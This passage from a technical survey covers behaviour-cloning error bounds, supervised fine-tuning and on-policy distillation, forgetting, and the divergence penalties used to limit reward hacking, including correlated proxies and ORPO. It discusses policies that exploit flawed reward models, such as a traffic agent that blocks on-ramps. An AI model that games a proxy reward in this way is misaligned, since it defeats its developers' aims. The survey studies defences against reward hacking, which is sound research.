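Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, study cloning with log loss, which maximises the probability of the demonstrated actions. Let R be the largest possible total reward, and suppose the expert is deterministic and belongs to a set Π of candidate policies. With probability at least 1 − δ, the clone loses at most

8R log(2|Π|/δ)/n

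The bound doesn't include the episode length. With R = 1, 1,000 candidate policies, 1,000 demonstrations and δ = 0.05, it is 0.085 whether an episode has ten steps or 10,000. If each step can earn a reward of 1, R equals the episode length T, and the bound grows linearly with T instead of quadratically.

The proof considers whole trajectories. Let ρ be the probability that the clone disagrees with the expert at least once during an episode. Until the first disagreement, both visit the same states, so ρ is the same whether we measure it on the expert's trajectories or on the clone's. Switching from one policy's states to the other's therefore doesn't add the extra factor of T that it does in the usual argument. The loss is at most Rρ, and with log loss, ρ shrinks in proportion to 1/n.

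The rates differ from those of Rajaraman and colleagues because the policies are parameterised differently. Suppose 50 demonstrations of 100 steps each show an expert that never leaves the task. If the clone has a single probability of leaving, shared by all steps, the data contain 5,000 observations and rule out probabilities much above 1 in 5,000. At that probability, the clone loses about 1 of its 100 reward. If each step has its own probability, the data contain only 50 observations of each. A probability of 1 in 50 at every step is then still plausible, and the clone would lose about 57.

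These rates, for rewards of up to 1 per step, leave out constants and logarithmic factors:

| Assumptions | Loss after n demonstrations |
|---|---|
| Separate policy for each step | ST²/n |
| Separate policies, known environment, deterministic expert | at most ST^1.5/n |
| Separate policies, deterministic expert that answers queries, mistakes cheap to correct | ST/n |
| Shared parameters, deterministic expert | T log\|Π\|/n |
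| Shared parameters, stochastic expert | T √(log\|Π\|/n) |

The last two rows apply to cloning, but Foster and colleagues prove that querying the expert can't improve on either rate for every policy class. They also construct cases where querying helps a great deal. In one, the expert's first action follows a complicated random pattern that cloning has to learn, but the correction afterwards is simple, and DAgger only has to learn that correction.

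For a stochastic expert, halving the loss takes four times as many demonstrations instead of twice as many, and the number needed to keep the total loss below a fixed amount can grow with T². That number again grows linearly with T if no single action changes the expert's expected reward by much.

These results all assume that Π contains the expert. If the best available policy still errs on a fraction ε of the expert's states, the loss can be of order RTε, which again grows with the horizon. The same paper's experiments show a related effect in a task that required closing brackets in the right order, where the clone's loss rose with episode length. The expert network needed for that task also became more complex as episodes grew longer. In a walking simulation and an Atari game, the clone's loss stayed flat.

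Continuous actions are another exception. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that imitation errors can grow exponentially with the horizon when the environment may be unstable. Tokens are discrete, so this result doesn't apply directly to text.

### Fine-tuning on demonstrations

Supervised fine-tuning of a language model is behaviour cloning with log loss and shared parameters. Averaged over the expert's responses, the model's log loss exceeds the expert's own entropy by

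K = Σ_t E_{π_E}[ KL(π_E(· | s_t) ‖ π(· | s_t)) ] = KL(π_E(y | x) ‖ π(y | x))

averaged over prompts, where s_t is the context at token t. On the token tree, this summed action KL is also the occupancy KL, up to the weights on positions. Supervised fine-tuning therefore matches visitation already. Cundy and Ermon (2023), in *SequenceMatch*, confirm this from the other direction. If a model can only append tokens, minimising KL(μ_E ‖ μ_π) is ordinary maximum likelihood with a weight of γ^t on each token.

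K limits the model's behaviour on text it generates itself as well as on the expert's text. For a reward between 0 and 1, the two policies' expected rewards differ by at most √(K/2). By the data-processing inequality, at least a fraction e^(−K) of the model's responses are ones the expert could have written.

Cundy and Ermon use a simple chain to argue that KL is a poor measure of this. Each token has probability ε of taking the text outside the data. The KL grows in proportion to the length T, while the probability of staying within the data shrinks exponentially, as (1 − ε)^T. But the KL in this example is K = −T log(1 − ε), so that probability is exactly e^(−K). With ε = 0.001 and 1,000 tokens, K is 1.0 and 37% of responses stay within the data.

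Errors can still compound because K can be large. If the excess loss averages 0.01 per token, K is 10 for a 1,000-token response, which is too large for either guarantee to be informative. For text written by people, nobody knows the expert's entropy, so developers can't calculate K from the training loss.

If the model can represent the expert exactly and has enough data, matching visitation in some other way leads to the same policy. When it can't, the direction of the KL matters. *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026) describes KL(π_E ‖ π) as penalising a student for missing anything the teacher considers likely, and KL(π ‖ π_E) as penalising what the student generates and the teacher considers unlikely. Suppose an expert uses two good answers equally often and writes nonsense once in 1,000 responses, and a small model has to choose between two imperfect policies:

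| | First answer | Second answer | Nonsense | KL(π_E ‖ π) | KL(π ‖ π_E) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad policy | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.88 |
| Narrow policy | 0.98 | 0.019 | 0.001 | 1.30 | 0.60 |

The broad policy scores better under the supervised fine-tuning objective, even though a fifth of its responses are nonsense. The narrow policy almost never gives the second answer but scores better under the reverse KL. Which policy is better depends on whether users care more about variety or about avoiding bad responses.

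### A backspace action

Cundy and Ermon also give the model an action that deletes the last token. Many action sequences then lead to the same text, so the token-tree equality no longer holds, and matching visited texts differs from copying actions. The model can now delete a wrong token and return to text that resembles the data. But as in the running example, the demonstrations never show a return, because finished text contains no deletions. During training, the method therefore inserts random tokens into the data, each followed by a backspace. It minimises a chi-squared divergence between the data's occupancy measure and an equal mixture of the data's and the model's.

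The SequenceMatch experiments fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on web text and scored its output with MAUVE, which measures similarity to human text (higher is better). SequenceMatch scored 0.91, against 0.85 for maximum likelihood. Adding the backspace to maximum likelihood gave 0.84, so the backspace alone didn't help. A method that penalises repetition scored 0.89, which is within the margin of error of SequenceMatch's score. SequenceMatch was slightly worse than maximum likelihood at predicting the next token, as expected, since maximum likelihood optimises exactly that.

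On arithmetic problems with 5,000 training questions, SequenceMatch was more accurate than maximum likelihood and behavioural cloning. It gained little when training included no inserted errors. Given four partial solutions with wrong digits, the model deleted the wrong digits in all four. Two of the four final answers printed in the paper are correct, although the number is three according to its caption.

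### On-policy distillation

When the expert is another language model, querying it is easy, because it can assign probabilities to any text. In on-policy distillation, a student model writes responses, a teacher model gives its next-token probabilities at every position, and the student minimises

E_{y∼π}[ Σ_t KL(π(· | x, y_{<t}) ‖ π_T(· | x, y_{<t})) ]

where π_T is the teacher. This is close to DAgger, with a full distribution in place of each label. It is also the KL-regularised objective with no reward and the teacher as the reference policy. *Trajectory-Refined Distillation* (2026) traces the method to papers from 2024 and to work by Thinking Machines Lab in 2025. It also describes self-distillation, where one model plays both roles and the teacher's copy can see the reference solution. *Do We Really Need KL Divergence for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) sets out a version with several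 teachers, each responsible for its own domain.

Training usually leaves out each token's effect on later contexts. *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (2026), for example, holds the distribution of prefixes fixed during each update and refreshes it later with new responses. However, including the effect worked best in Tang and Munos's distillation experiment.

Training on the student's own text isn't always statistically better than training on the teacher's. *Reverse-KL Policy Distillation* (2026) proves that teacher-written text can be enough to minimise the reverse KL. With teacher-written text, the best achievable rate is the same whether the student sees the teacher's full distribution or only the probability of the token the teacher wrote. With student-written text, the difference can matter. If the teacher gives probability 0.3 to the token the student chose, the student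 learns that the other tokens share the remaining 0.7, but not which of them are likely. Text from the teacher would soon show this. Some systems do use only the sampled token's probability, partly because computing the KL over the full vocabulary takes a lot of memory on long responses (*Trust Region On-Policy Distillation*, 2026). *Reverse-KL Policy Distillation* also shows that common on-policy objectives can fail when they evaluate candidate students only on text from past students.

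DAgger's guarantee also relies on an expert that can recover from mistakes. After a wrong step in a proof, however, a language-model teacher may assign high probability to a continuation that builds on the mistake. *Your Teacher Can't Help You Here* (2026) argues that the teacher's guidance becomes less reliable further along a student's response. *Correcting or Continuing?* (2026) examines what students learn from their own errors, and includes a stress test in which the teacher is also given the reference solution. The solution gives the teacher information about how to recover, much as DAgger assumes the expert has.

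Another advantage of teacher-written text, as Zhao and colleagues point out, is that it can expose a model to behaviour the model wouldn't reliably produce itself. A student that almost never starts a certain kind of argument gets almost no feedback on how to finish one. On-policy training then has few examples to learn from until demonstrations have made such arguments more common.

### Why on-policy training forgets less

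Fine-tuning a model on a new task can damage its other abilities, an effect called catastrophic forgetting. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers and had no explicit KL penalty. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions and tool use, and a 7-billion-parameter robot model on picking up a can. For each method, they trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs between performance on the new task and on earlier ones. As the new skill improved, performance on earlier tasks barely changed with reinforcement learning but dropped with supervised fine-tuning, most sharply after training on mathematics.

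They looked for a quantity that predicted forgetting whichever method had produced the model. The best was KL(π_0 ‖ π), where π_0 is the original model, averaged over prompts from the *new* task. They tested the alternatives on a small network that first learned to classify clothing and labelled digits as even or odd, with any even digit counting as a correct label for an even one. It then trained further on the digits alone. Quadratic fits explained these shares of the variation in forgetting:

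| Predictor | Share explained (R²) |
|---|---|
| KL(π_0 ‖ π) | 0.96 |
| KL(π ‖ π_0) | 0.93 |
| Total variation | 0.80 |
| Change in the network's weights, by three measures | 0.34 to 0.58 |

For the language models, the fit with KL(π_0 ‖ π) explained 0.71.

A further test on the digits supported the KL explanation. Shenfeld and colleagues trained the network with supervised learning on the correct labelling closest in KL to the original network. It forgot even less than with reinforcement learning. So supervised training need not cause more forgetting than reinforcement learning if its targets are close to what the model already does.

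Reinforcement learning finds a correct policy close to the original model without being given one to copy, because it reweights responses that the model already gives. With a reward of 1 for correct answers and 0 otherwise, an idealised policy gradient provably converges to the fully correct policy with the smallest KL(π ‖ π_0), where π_0 is the original model. This policy is π_0 conditioned on being correct. If the original model was right 20% of the time, the KL is log 5, or 1.6. Training it to always give one particular correct answer that it used to give 1% of the time would give a KL of log 100, or 4.6.

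The theorem concerns KL(π ‖ π_0), while the best predictor of forgetting is KL(π_0 ‖ π), which is infinite if π never gives a wrong answer that the original model π_0 could give. For any fixed accuracy below 100%, the same policy minimises both KLs. It keeps the original model's relative probabilities among the correct answers and among the incorrect ones.

Being on-policy seems to matter more than learning from mistakes, the explanation Lai and colleagues had proposed. Shenfeld and colleagues compared four objectives on the science questions. The two that used the model's own responses had similar trade-offs, although only one learned from wrong answers. The two that used outside data also had similar trade-offs to each other, but they moved further from the original model for the same accuracy.

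Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, also found less forgetting with reinforcement learning. They ran experiments on instruction following, general knowledge and arithmetic puzzles, using four Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Removing the explicit KL penalty (β = 0.05) made little difference, except for the Llama models on instruction following. A penalty on distance from the original model therefore doesn't account for most of the effect.

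Another of their results fits the KL explanation less well. They trained one baseline on the original model's own correct responses. The target of this training is the original model conditioned on being correct, which is the fully correct policy closest to the original. The baseline still forgot much more than reinforcement learning did at similar accuracy, possibly because a model that closely fits a fixed sample of responses moves away from the distribution they came from.

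The direction of the KL doesn't explain the difference by itself either. Chen and colleagues simulated a policy with bell-shaped distributions, using one peak for old knowledge and another for the new task. When a single-peaked policy moved to cover 90% more of the new target, it lost 0.64 of its overlap with the old target under the forward KL, which supervised fine-tuning minimises, and 0.70 under the reverse KL. When the policy started with two peaks, it lost 0.12 under the forward KL, while minimising the reverse KL moved the second peak and left the first largely intact.

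No theorem supports the link between KL on new prompts and performance on old ones either. Every state in a conversation contains its prompt, so contexts from the new task and the old tasks never overlap. The KL on new prompts therefore does not limit how much behaviour changes on old ones. Any connection has to come from the parameters the tasks share, and Shenfeld and colleagues say the mechanism is unknown.

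Reducing forgetting may not require full reinforcement learning. Chen and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning caused substantially less forgetting when they generated new training responses from the current model at the start of each epoch (one pass through the training prompts).

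## What closeness to the reference guarantees when the reward is flawed

Staying near the reference policy is supposed to limit the damage from a flawed reward. How well it does so depends on the measure of closeness.

Suppose a chatbot's reward model has an exploit, a kind of response that scores very highly but is worthless or harmful. The reference policy gives such a response once in a million times, and the trained policy gives it 1% of the time. The table gives the size of this change by three measures. The last column treats each value as a limit and shows how often, at most, a policy within that limit could give an exploit response that was a million times rarer under the reference.

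| Measure | Value when one in a million becomes 1% | Highest probability that value allows at a reference probability of 10⁻¹² |
|---|---|---|
| KL | 0.082 | 0.39% |
| Chi-squared | 100 | 0.001% |
| Largest probability ratio | 10,000 | 0.000001% |

If the exploit is a million times rarer under the reference, the maximum rate at which the policy can use it falls by a factor of only 2.6 under a KL limit, because KL depends on the logarithm of the ratio between policy and reference. That maximum falls by a factor of 1,000 under a chi-squared limit and by a factor of a million under a limit on the ratio itself.

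### Capping the probability ratio

If no response becomes more than k times as likely as under the reference, the expected value of any non-negative cost is at most k times its value under the reference. This bound holds even if the designer doesn't know which responses are costly. Suppose only the exploit has a cost, of 1,000 per use, and the reference uses it once in a million responses, so the reference's expected cost is 0.001. Setting k to 100 keeps the trained policy's expected cost to at most 0.1, whereas a policy that uses the exploit 1% of the time has an expected cost of 10.

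The policy with the highest proxy reward under such a cap is a quantilizer, which Taylor proposed in 2016 and Laidlaw and colleagues list as an alternative to a penalty. A quantilizer picks at random from the best-scoring fraction f of the reference's responses, so no response becomes more than 1/f times as likely as it was under the reference. Best-of-N sampling similarly makes no response more than N times as likely.

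A quantilizer with f = 1% has a KL divergence from the reference of log 100, or about 4.6, which is 56 times that of the policy that uses the exploit 1% of the time. Its chi-squared divergence is 99, about the same as that policy's. But the quantilizer uses the exploit at most once in 10,000 responses.

The cap only helps if the reference's expected cost is acceptable. It must also apply to whole responses, because increases in probability at individual tokens multiply across a response. The cap limits good responses as much as bad ones, so a quantilizer with f = 1% can give an excellent answer at most 100 times as often as the reference does.

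### Rewards with heavy tails

A reward has a heavy tail if the probability that it exceeds t falls more slowly than any exponential function of t. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference, a policy can have an arbitrarily high expected proxy reward and an arbitrarily small KL to the reference at the same time.

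The proof constructs a new distribution by raising the total probability of rewards above a threshold t to c/t, for a constant c, while keeping the relative probabilities the same among rewards above t and among the rest. This raises the average reward by at least about c. The KL divergence from the reference is roughly c/t times the logarithm of the ratio between the new and original probabilities of a reward above t. With a heavy tail, that logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the KL shrinks to zero as t grows.

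For example, suppose the reference's reward exceeds t with probability 1/t³, for t of at least 1. Its mean is 1.5 and its standard deviation is 0.87. Each row of the table raises the mean by about 10:

| Rewards made more likely | Reference probability | New probability | KL | Chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 100 | 10⁻⁶ | 6.7% | 0.68 | 4,400 |
| Above 10,000 | 10⁻¹² | 0.067% | 0.013 | 440,000 |
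| Above 1,000,000 | 10⁻¹⁸ | 0.00067% | 0.00019 | 44 million |

The KL-regularised objective has no maximum here because the normaliser Z(x) in the formula for the best policy is infinite for every β. Z(x) is the average of exp(reward/β) under the reference policy.

The same construction works for language models. Kwa and colleagues reweight whole responses by their reward, then compute the token probabilities that produce the new distribution. They note that replacing the action KL with an occupancy KL wouldn't help.

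In the "catastrophic Goodhart" theorem, the policy gets an enormous proxy reward with a tiny KL. If the true reward is light-tailed, it can't change much at that KL, so it stays about where it started rather than collapsing as the name suggests.

A limit on chi-squared prevents the runaway gain in this example. By the finite-variance bound, raising the mean by 10 requires a chi-squared divergence of at least (10/0.87)², or about 133. If the tail fell as 1/t^1.5, the variance would be infinite and a limit on chi-squared would not prevent the runaway gain either. A cap on the ratio still would, since it requires only a finite mean.

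Kruse, Schneider and Schweizer (*What's in a ball?*, 2015) had found the same weakness of KL in financial risk models. Around a heavy-tailed reference, every KL ball, however small, contains distributions with no finite mean. They also studied a family of polynomial divergences that includes chi-squared, up to a constant factor. Around a lognormal reference, these allow only tails much like the reference's own. Kruse and colleagues considered this too restrictive, because a risk manager can't rule out heavier tails in the real world. But in training, the developer chooses which policies to allow, so the restriction is mostly an advantage.

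Bounding the reward can be a disadvantage if the true reward is also heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent. Clipping its profits would bound its reward, but very large gains or losses would then count no more than those at the clipping limits.

### When the proxy's errors are harmless

Suppose the proxy is the true reward V plus an error X that is independent of V under the reference. The best policy multiplies each response's reference probability by exp((V + X)/β), which is exp(V/β) times exp(X/β). If the averages of both factors are finite, V has the same distribution as if training had used the true reward alone with the same β. The error only adds to the KL divergence from the reference. Kwa and colleagues prove a related result, that if V has no upper limit and V and X both have light tails, the expected true reward grows without limit as β approaches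 zero.

They also study conditioning on a proxy reward above a threshold, which is what a quantilizer does. If the error X and the true reward V are independent normal variables with the same variance, half of any gain in the proxy is a gain in true reward. If X has a sufficiently heavier tail than V, the expected true reward returns to the reference's average as the threshold rises, because nearly all very high proxy rewards come from extreme errors. A quantilizer therefore limits the harm from errors, but it may not improve on the reference's true reward.

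Independence is a strong assumption, and having errors that average to zero at every level of true reward isn't enough to replace it. In a counterexample from Kwa and colleagues, V is a standard normal variable. The error is normal with variance 4 when V is between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. Very high scores then almost always come from large errors, so V stays between −1 and 1. (The paper gives the limit of its average as 0, but it is 1, because a higher V makes it easier to pass the threshold.)

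Kwa and colleagues tested whether two real reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, have heavy-tailed scores. On responses from a Llama chat model, the larger model's scores looked approximately normal. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. A policy that used the highest-scoring sequence 1% of the time would gain less than 0.03 in reward at a KL divergence of 13.35, a very small gain for that much divergence.

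So heavy tails probably didn't explain the failures of reward models like these. Gao and colleagues had nonetheless found that true quality fell as training raised proxy scores. Kwa and colleagues, who point this out, suggest that errors and true quality are not independent, since responses that exploit the reward model may also be worse.

### Coverage of the training data

A reward model can also be wrong because it has seen too little data. Suppose its training responses came from the reference policy, and let e(y) be its error on response y. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average error under a new policy satisfies

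E_π[ |e| ] ≤ √C · √(E_ref[e²]), with C = E_π[π/π_ref] = 1 + χ²(π ‖ π_ref)

The coverage coefficient C is 1 for the reference and grows as the policy moves towards responses that are rare in the data. If the reward model in the opening example is wrong by 1 on the exploit and right everywhere else, its root-mean-square error on reference responses is only 0.001. C is 101 for the new policy, so the bound on its average error is 0.01005, and the actual average error is 0.01.

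In *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) use this connection to argue that KL is too weak a penalty. Their method, χPO, changes one line of DPO, replacing β log z with β(z + log z) in the formula for the reward, where z is the ratio π/π_ref. This corresponds to penalising both chi-squared and KL, with chi-squared defined as half its usual value. They keep the KL term because a chi-squared penalty alone can set some probabilities to zero, which breaks DPO's derivation.

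For large z, the term z dominates, so the optimal ratio grows roughly linearly with the reward instead of exponentially. Take again the case of β = 0.1, where one rare response earns 1 and everything else earns 0:

| Reference probability of the response | Best policy, KL | Best policy, chi-squared and KL |
|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 2.2% | 0.0009% |
| One in a thousand | 96% | 0.9% |

The stronger penalty helps if the rare response is an exploit, but it also prevents the policy from learning a rare response that is the right answer to a difficult question.

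Huang and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the policy π̂ that χPO learns from n preference pairs satisfies

J(π′) − J(π̂) ≲ V e^(2R) √( C(π′) log(|Π|/δ)/n )

for a comparison policy π′, with β chosen to suit it. Here R is the largest reward, V limits the range of rewards that the policies in the class Π can represent, and ≲ leaves out a constant. The bound depends on how well the data cover π′, not on how well they cover every policy in Π. Matching a policy with C = 101 takes about 101 times as many pairs as matching the reference itself.

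This result gives a rate, and the constants can be large, since e^(2R) is about 22,000 at R = 5. It also assumes that people's choices follow the true reward with some random noise, so that more data removes the errors. If raters consistently prefer confident answers to correct ones, χPO will learn that preference, however good the coverage.

Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, measure coverage against the reward model's training data instead of the reference policy. They compared responses generated during training with the initial model's responses, using a stronger reward model as the judge. The proxy reward model ranked the better response higher 75.91% of the time when its training data supported every token, but only 58.10% of the time otherwise.

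Their method gives unsupported tokens the lowest possible value and does not penalise the others. It provably converges to the policy with the highest proxy reward among those that use only supported tokens. The policy can therefore move far from the reference while staying within the data's support, which a KL penalty would discourage. But support is a yes-or-no condition, so a rare response made of supported tokens can become the policy's usual answer.

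### Correlated proxies

A proxy can be useful even if its errors are large and more data won't remove them. Laidlaw and colleagues require only that it correlate with the true reward on the reference policy's behaviour. Write R for the true reward, R̃ for the proxy, and σ and σ̃ for their standard deviations under μ_ref. Standardise both rewards:

Z = (R − E_ref[R])/σ, Z̃ = (R̃ − E_ref[R̃])/σ̃

R̃ is an r-correlated proxy if E_ref[Z Z̃] = r > 0, where r now denotes a correlation rather than a reward. The definition allows the proxy to be completely wrong where the reference policy rarely goes. For example, in a traffic simulation, high average speed is correlated with short journeys under normal driving. But a policy trained to maximise average speed blocks the on-ramps, which keeps the motorway moving while cars on the ramps are stuck.

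Laidlaw and colleagues speak of reward hacking when a policy optimised for such a proxy earns less true reward than the reference. To bound the risk, let Δ and Δ̃ be the changes in true and proxy return from the reference to π, and let χ² be the chi-squared divergence between the occupancy measures. Then

Δ/σ ≥ (1/r) [ Δ̃/σ̃ − √((1 − r²) χ²) ]

The proof applies the finite-variance bound to the difference Z̃ − rZ. Under the reference, this has a mean of zero and a variance of

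1 + r² − 2r · r = 1 − r²

Its average under π is therefore at most √((1 − r²)χ²). That average is also Δ̃/σ̃ − rΔ/σ, and rearranging gives the result.

This suggests maximising the proxy return minus σ̃√(1 − r²) times the *square root* of chi-squared. If the penalised gain is positive, the true reward has improved. The bound requires only that the rewards have finite variances, so they can be unbounded.

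### When the bound can't certify a gain

The bound is positive only if Δ̃/σ̃ exceeds √(1 − r²) · √χ². The largest proxy gain that any reward could produce at that divergence is √χ², in units of σ̃. The policy must therefore turn its change in visits into proxy reward very efficiently:

| Correlation r | Share of the largest possible proxy gain needed |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 95% |
| 0.5 | 87% |
| 0.9 | 44% |

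An agent may be unable to do this because it can't control everything that affects the proxy. Lemma A.3 of Laidlaw and colleagues shows that for every r between 0 and 1 there is a problem in which some policy improves both rewards but the bound isn't positive for any policy.

At r = 0.5, their example amounts to a chatbot that receives two kinds of prompt. On two thirds of prompts, it can give a good or a bad answer, and the reference gives each half the time. On the rest, every answer earns the same:

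| | Share under the reference | True reward | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| First kind of prompt, good answer | 1/3 | 1 | 1 |
| First kind of prompt, bad answer | 1/3 | −1 | 0 |
| Second kind of prompt | 1/3 | 0 | −1 |

Always giving the good answer raises the proxy return by 0.33 and the true return by 0.67, but the bound only guarantees that the true return falls by no more than 0.49. A smaller change towards good answers shrinks the proxy gain and the penalty by the same factor, so the bound stays negative.

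Much of the proxy's variation here comes from the prompt, which the chatbot doesn't control. We can remove this variation by subtracting each prompt's average reward under the reference, a step Laidlaw and colleagues don't take. This doesn't change any comparison between policies. The proxy then becomes ½ for good answers, −½ for bad ones and 0 on the second kind of prompt. Its correlation with the true reward is now 1, and the bound is 0.67, which equals the true gain.

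This works for all the lemma's examples because in each the agent chooses only once, between two actions. It doesn't help when the proxy gives the wrong reward differences between answers to the same prompt. For every r, Laidlaw and colleagues also construct problems in which the bound can be positive and maximising it leads to the best policy for the true reward. In their experiments, the penalised objective often raised the true reward.

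### A counterexample for action penalties

Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that penalties on action probabilities can't give this kind of guarantee. The theorem covers any f-divergence between action distributions, averaged over the states the new policy visits, and any increasing function of that average. For each such penalty and each r, there is a problem with an r-correlated proxy where some policy raises the penalised proxy return but lowers the true return.

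The construction contains the running example. With γ = 0.99 and r = 0.5, there are four states, and the agent can only move from the third to the fourth:

| State | True reward | Proxy reward | Reference visitation | New visitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | +1 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| 2 | −1 | −1 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| 3 (on task) | +1 | −1 | 0.125 | 0.083 |
| 4 (off task) | −1 | +1 | 0.125 | 0.167 |

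The proxy matches the true reward in the first two states, where the reference spends three quarters of its time, and has the wrong sign in the other two. The correlation is therefore 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5. The reference leaves state 3 with probability 0.01 per step, and the new policy leaves it with probability 0.02. This difference raises the proxy return by 0.083 and lowers the true return by the same amount.

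The average action KL is only 0.0003, so the policy scores higher than the reference policy on the penalised proxy for any β below about 250. The occupancy KL is 0.014 and the summed action KL is 0.033.

A larger β would rule out this policy at γ = 0.99, but in the theorem the penalty is set before the discount. If γ moves closer to 1 and both leaving probabilities shrink in proportion to 1 − γ, the average action KL does too, while the true loss stays near 0.083. So no single penalty on the average KL can work for every horizon.

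The summed action KL stays near 0.032 in this limit, so the theorem doesn't rule out a penalty on the sum. It therefore doesn't show that every penalty based on action probabilities must fail.

### What a penalty on the sum can guarantee

An ordinary penalty of β times the summed KL still can't rule out a loss of true return. For a small change in policy, the proxy gain is proportional to the size of the change, while the KL is proportional to its square. With β = 10 in the four-state example, raising the probability of leaving from 0.01 to 0.011 raises the proxy return by 0.012 and the penalty by only 0.006, but lowers the true return by 0.012.

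A square-root penalty on the sum does give a guarantee when the proxy's errors are bounded. None of the papers above derives it, but it follows from results already established. Let w be the range of the error R̃ − R, from its lowest value to its highest. By the bounded-range argument, the average error changes by at most w times the total variation between the occupancy measures. Pinsker's inequality and K_occ ≤ K_sum then give

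Δ ≥ Δ̃ − w √(K_sum/2)

If the right side is positive, the true return has risen. The coefficient w/√2 doesn't depend on the discount. The same penalty written in terms of the average action KL is w√(K_avg/(2(1 − γ))), whose coefficient grows without limit as γ approaches 1, so the bound doesn't contradict the theorem.

An ordinary KL penalty gives a weaker form of protection. Because w√(K_sum/2) is at most βK_sum + w²/(8β),

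Δ ≥ Δ̃ − βK_sum − w²/(8β)

A policy that does better than the reference on the KL-penalised proxy can therefore lose at most w²/(8β) of true return. The same inequality applies to the usual RLHF penalty if K_sum is the KL between whole responses. With errors between −0.1 and 0.1, w is 0.2, and at β = 0.1 the loss is at most 0.05. With errors between −0.5 and 0.5 and the same β, the bound is 1.25, which guarantees nothing for a reward between 0 and 1.

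The square-root guarantee can certify a gain only if w is smaller than the proxy's range. Otherwise the penalty is at least as large as any proxy gain, so the reference is the safest policy by this measure. In the four-state example, the error ranges from −2 to 2 and the proxy only from −1 to 1. The bound for the policy that leaves twice as often is −0.43, weaker than the −0.26 that follows from the true reward's range alone.

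The chi-squared bound allows very large reward errors, provided they are rare under the reference and the new policy doesn't make them much more common. The KL bound requires a limit on the error everywhere, including in places the reference almost never visits, and a reward model's accuracy on reference responses can't establish that limit.

### Optimising for the worst correlated reward

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, replace the penalty with a max-min problem. The true reward could be any function with a given mean and standard deviation under the reference and a correlation of r with the proxy. They score each policy under whichever of these rewards is worst for it, and training looks for the policy with the highest score.

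The worst case has an exact formula. Write the standardised true reward as

Z = r Z̃ + √(1 − r²) W

where W has mean 0 and variance 1 under the reference and is uncorrelated with Z̃. The adversary can choose W but not Z̃. Let E = Δ̃/σ̃ be the standardised proxy gain. The visit ratio μ_π/μ_ref has variance χ² under the reference, and its covariance with Z̃ is E. The proxy therefore accounts for E² of that variance, which leaves χ² − E² for W to exploit. The worst W is lowest where the remaining part of the visit ratio is highest, so the true reward improves by at least

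Δ/σ ≥ r E − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − E²)

Liu and colleagues derive this with Lagrange multipliers. It improves on the original bound because the original lets the error exploit all of the change in visits, including the part that produced the proxy gain. In the four-state example, the policy that leaves twice as often has E = 0.083 and χ² = 0.0282:

| Bound | Lowest possible change in true return |
|---|---|
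| Original chi-squared bound | −0.125 |
| Max-min bound | −0.085 |
| Max-min bound, using state visitation only | −0.083 |

The last bound is valid because the rewards depend only on the state, and it equals the true change of −0.083. The counterexample's true reward is therefore the worst possible given its correlation with the proxy.

Despite this improvement, the max-min bound guarantees a gain in exactly the same cases as the original. Setting it above zero and squaring gives E² > (1 − r²)χ², which is the original condition, so Lemma A.3 applies to the max-min bound too. The bounds differ in how much gain they guarantee. With r = 0.9 and a proxy gain that is 80% of the largest possible, the original bound guarantees 0.40√χ² and the max-min bound 0.46√χ², in units of σ.

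Liu and colleagues describe the original method as relying on one fixed proxy and giving a weak worst-case guarantee. The guarantee is weak because its bound is loose, but the bound holds for every true reward in their set. The two objectives can still lead to different policies, because they trade proxy reward against changes in visits at different rates.

Both objectives are hard to apply because the correlation r depends on the unknown true reward, and Liu and colleagues say there is no principled way to choose the best value. A developer could estimate r by having people carefully score a sample of the reference's behaviour. An underestimate is safe because both bounds rise with r.

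Both methods also estimate the visit ratio with a classifier, as GAIL does. Liu and colleagues prove that the estimation error has two parts, an approximation error and a sampling error that shrinks with the fourth root of the sample size, so halving the sampling error takes 16 times as much data. The classifier has the fewest examples where the reference almost never goes, which is where the estimate matters most.

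The set of possible rewards may also include many implausible ones, which can make the policy too cautious. Liu and colleagues therefore also study rewards that are weighted sums of known features, with non-negative weights. In the traffic simulation, these features might include journey time, acceleration and the distance between cars. The adversary then has fewer rewards to choose from, so a policy's worst-case performance is never lower than before, and the weights it chooses show which features the policy does poorly on. The worst-case guarantee no longer holds if the true reward depends on a feature that was left out.

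## Experiments comparing penalties on visitation and on actions

The chi-squared guarantee depends on how much more often a new policy visits each state-action pair than the reference does. In large environments nobody can count these visits, so the penalty must use an estimate. Laidlaw and colleagues developed Occupancy-Regularized Policy Optimization (ORPO) for this purpose. The acronym also stands for odds ratio preference optimisation, an unrelated method for training language models on preferences.

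### How ORPO works

ORPO maximises the proxy return minus λ√χ²(μ_π ‖ μ_ref), where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The derivative of chi-squared with respect to μ_π(s, a) is 2μ_π/μ_ref, and taking the square root divides this by 2√χ². The penalty therefore has the same gradient as subtracting (λ/√χ²) · μ_π/μ_ref from the reward, with the ratio and χ² held fixed during the update. Each round of training has five steps:

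1. Run the current policy and the reference policy to collect trajectories from both.
2. Train a classifier, also called a discriminator, to tell which policy produced each state-action pair. With equal samples, the ideal output is d̂ = log(μ_π/μ_ref).
3. Estimate χ² by averaging e^d̂ − 1 over the current policy's pairs.
4. Replace each proxy reward R̃ with R̃ − (λ/√χ²)(e^d̂ − 1).
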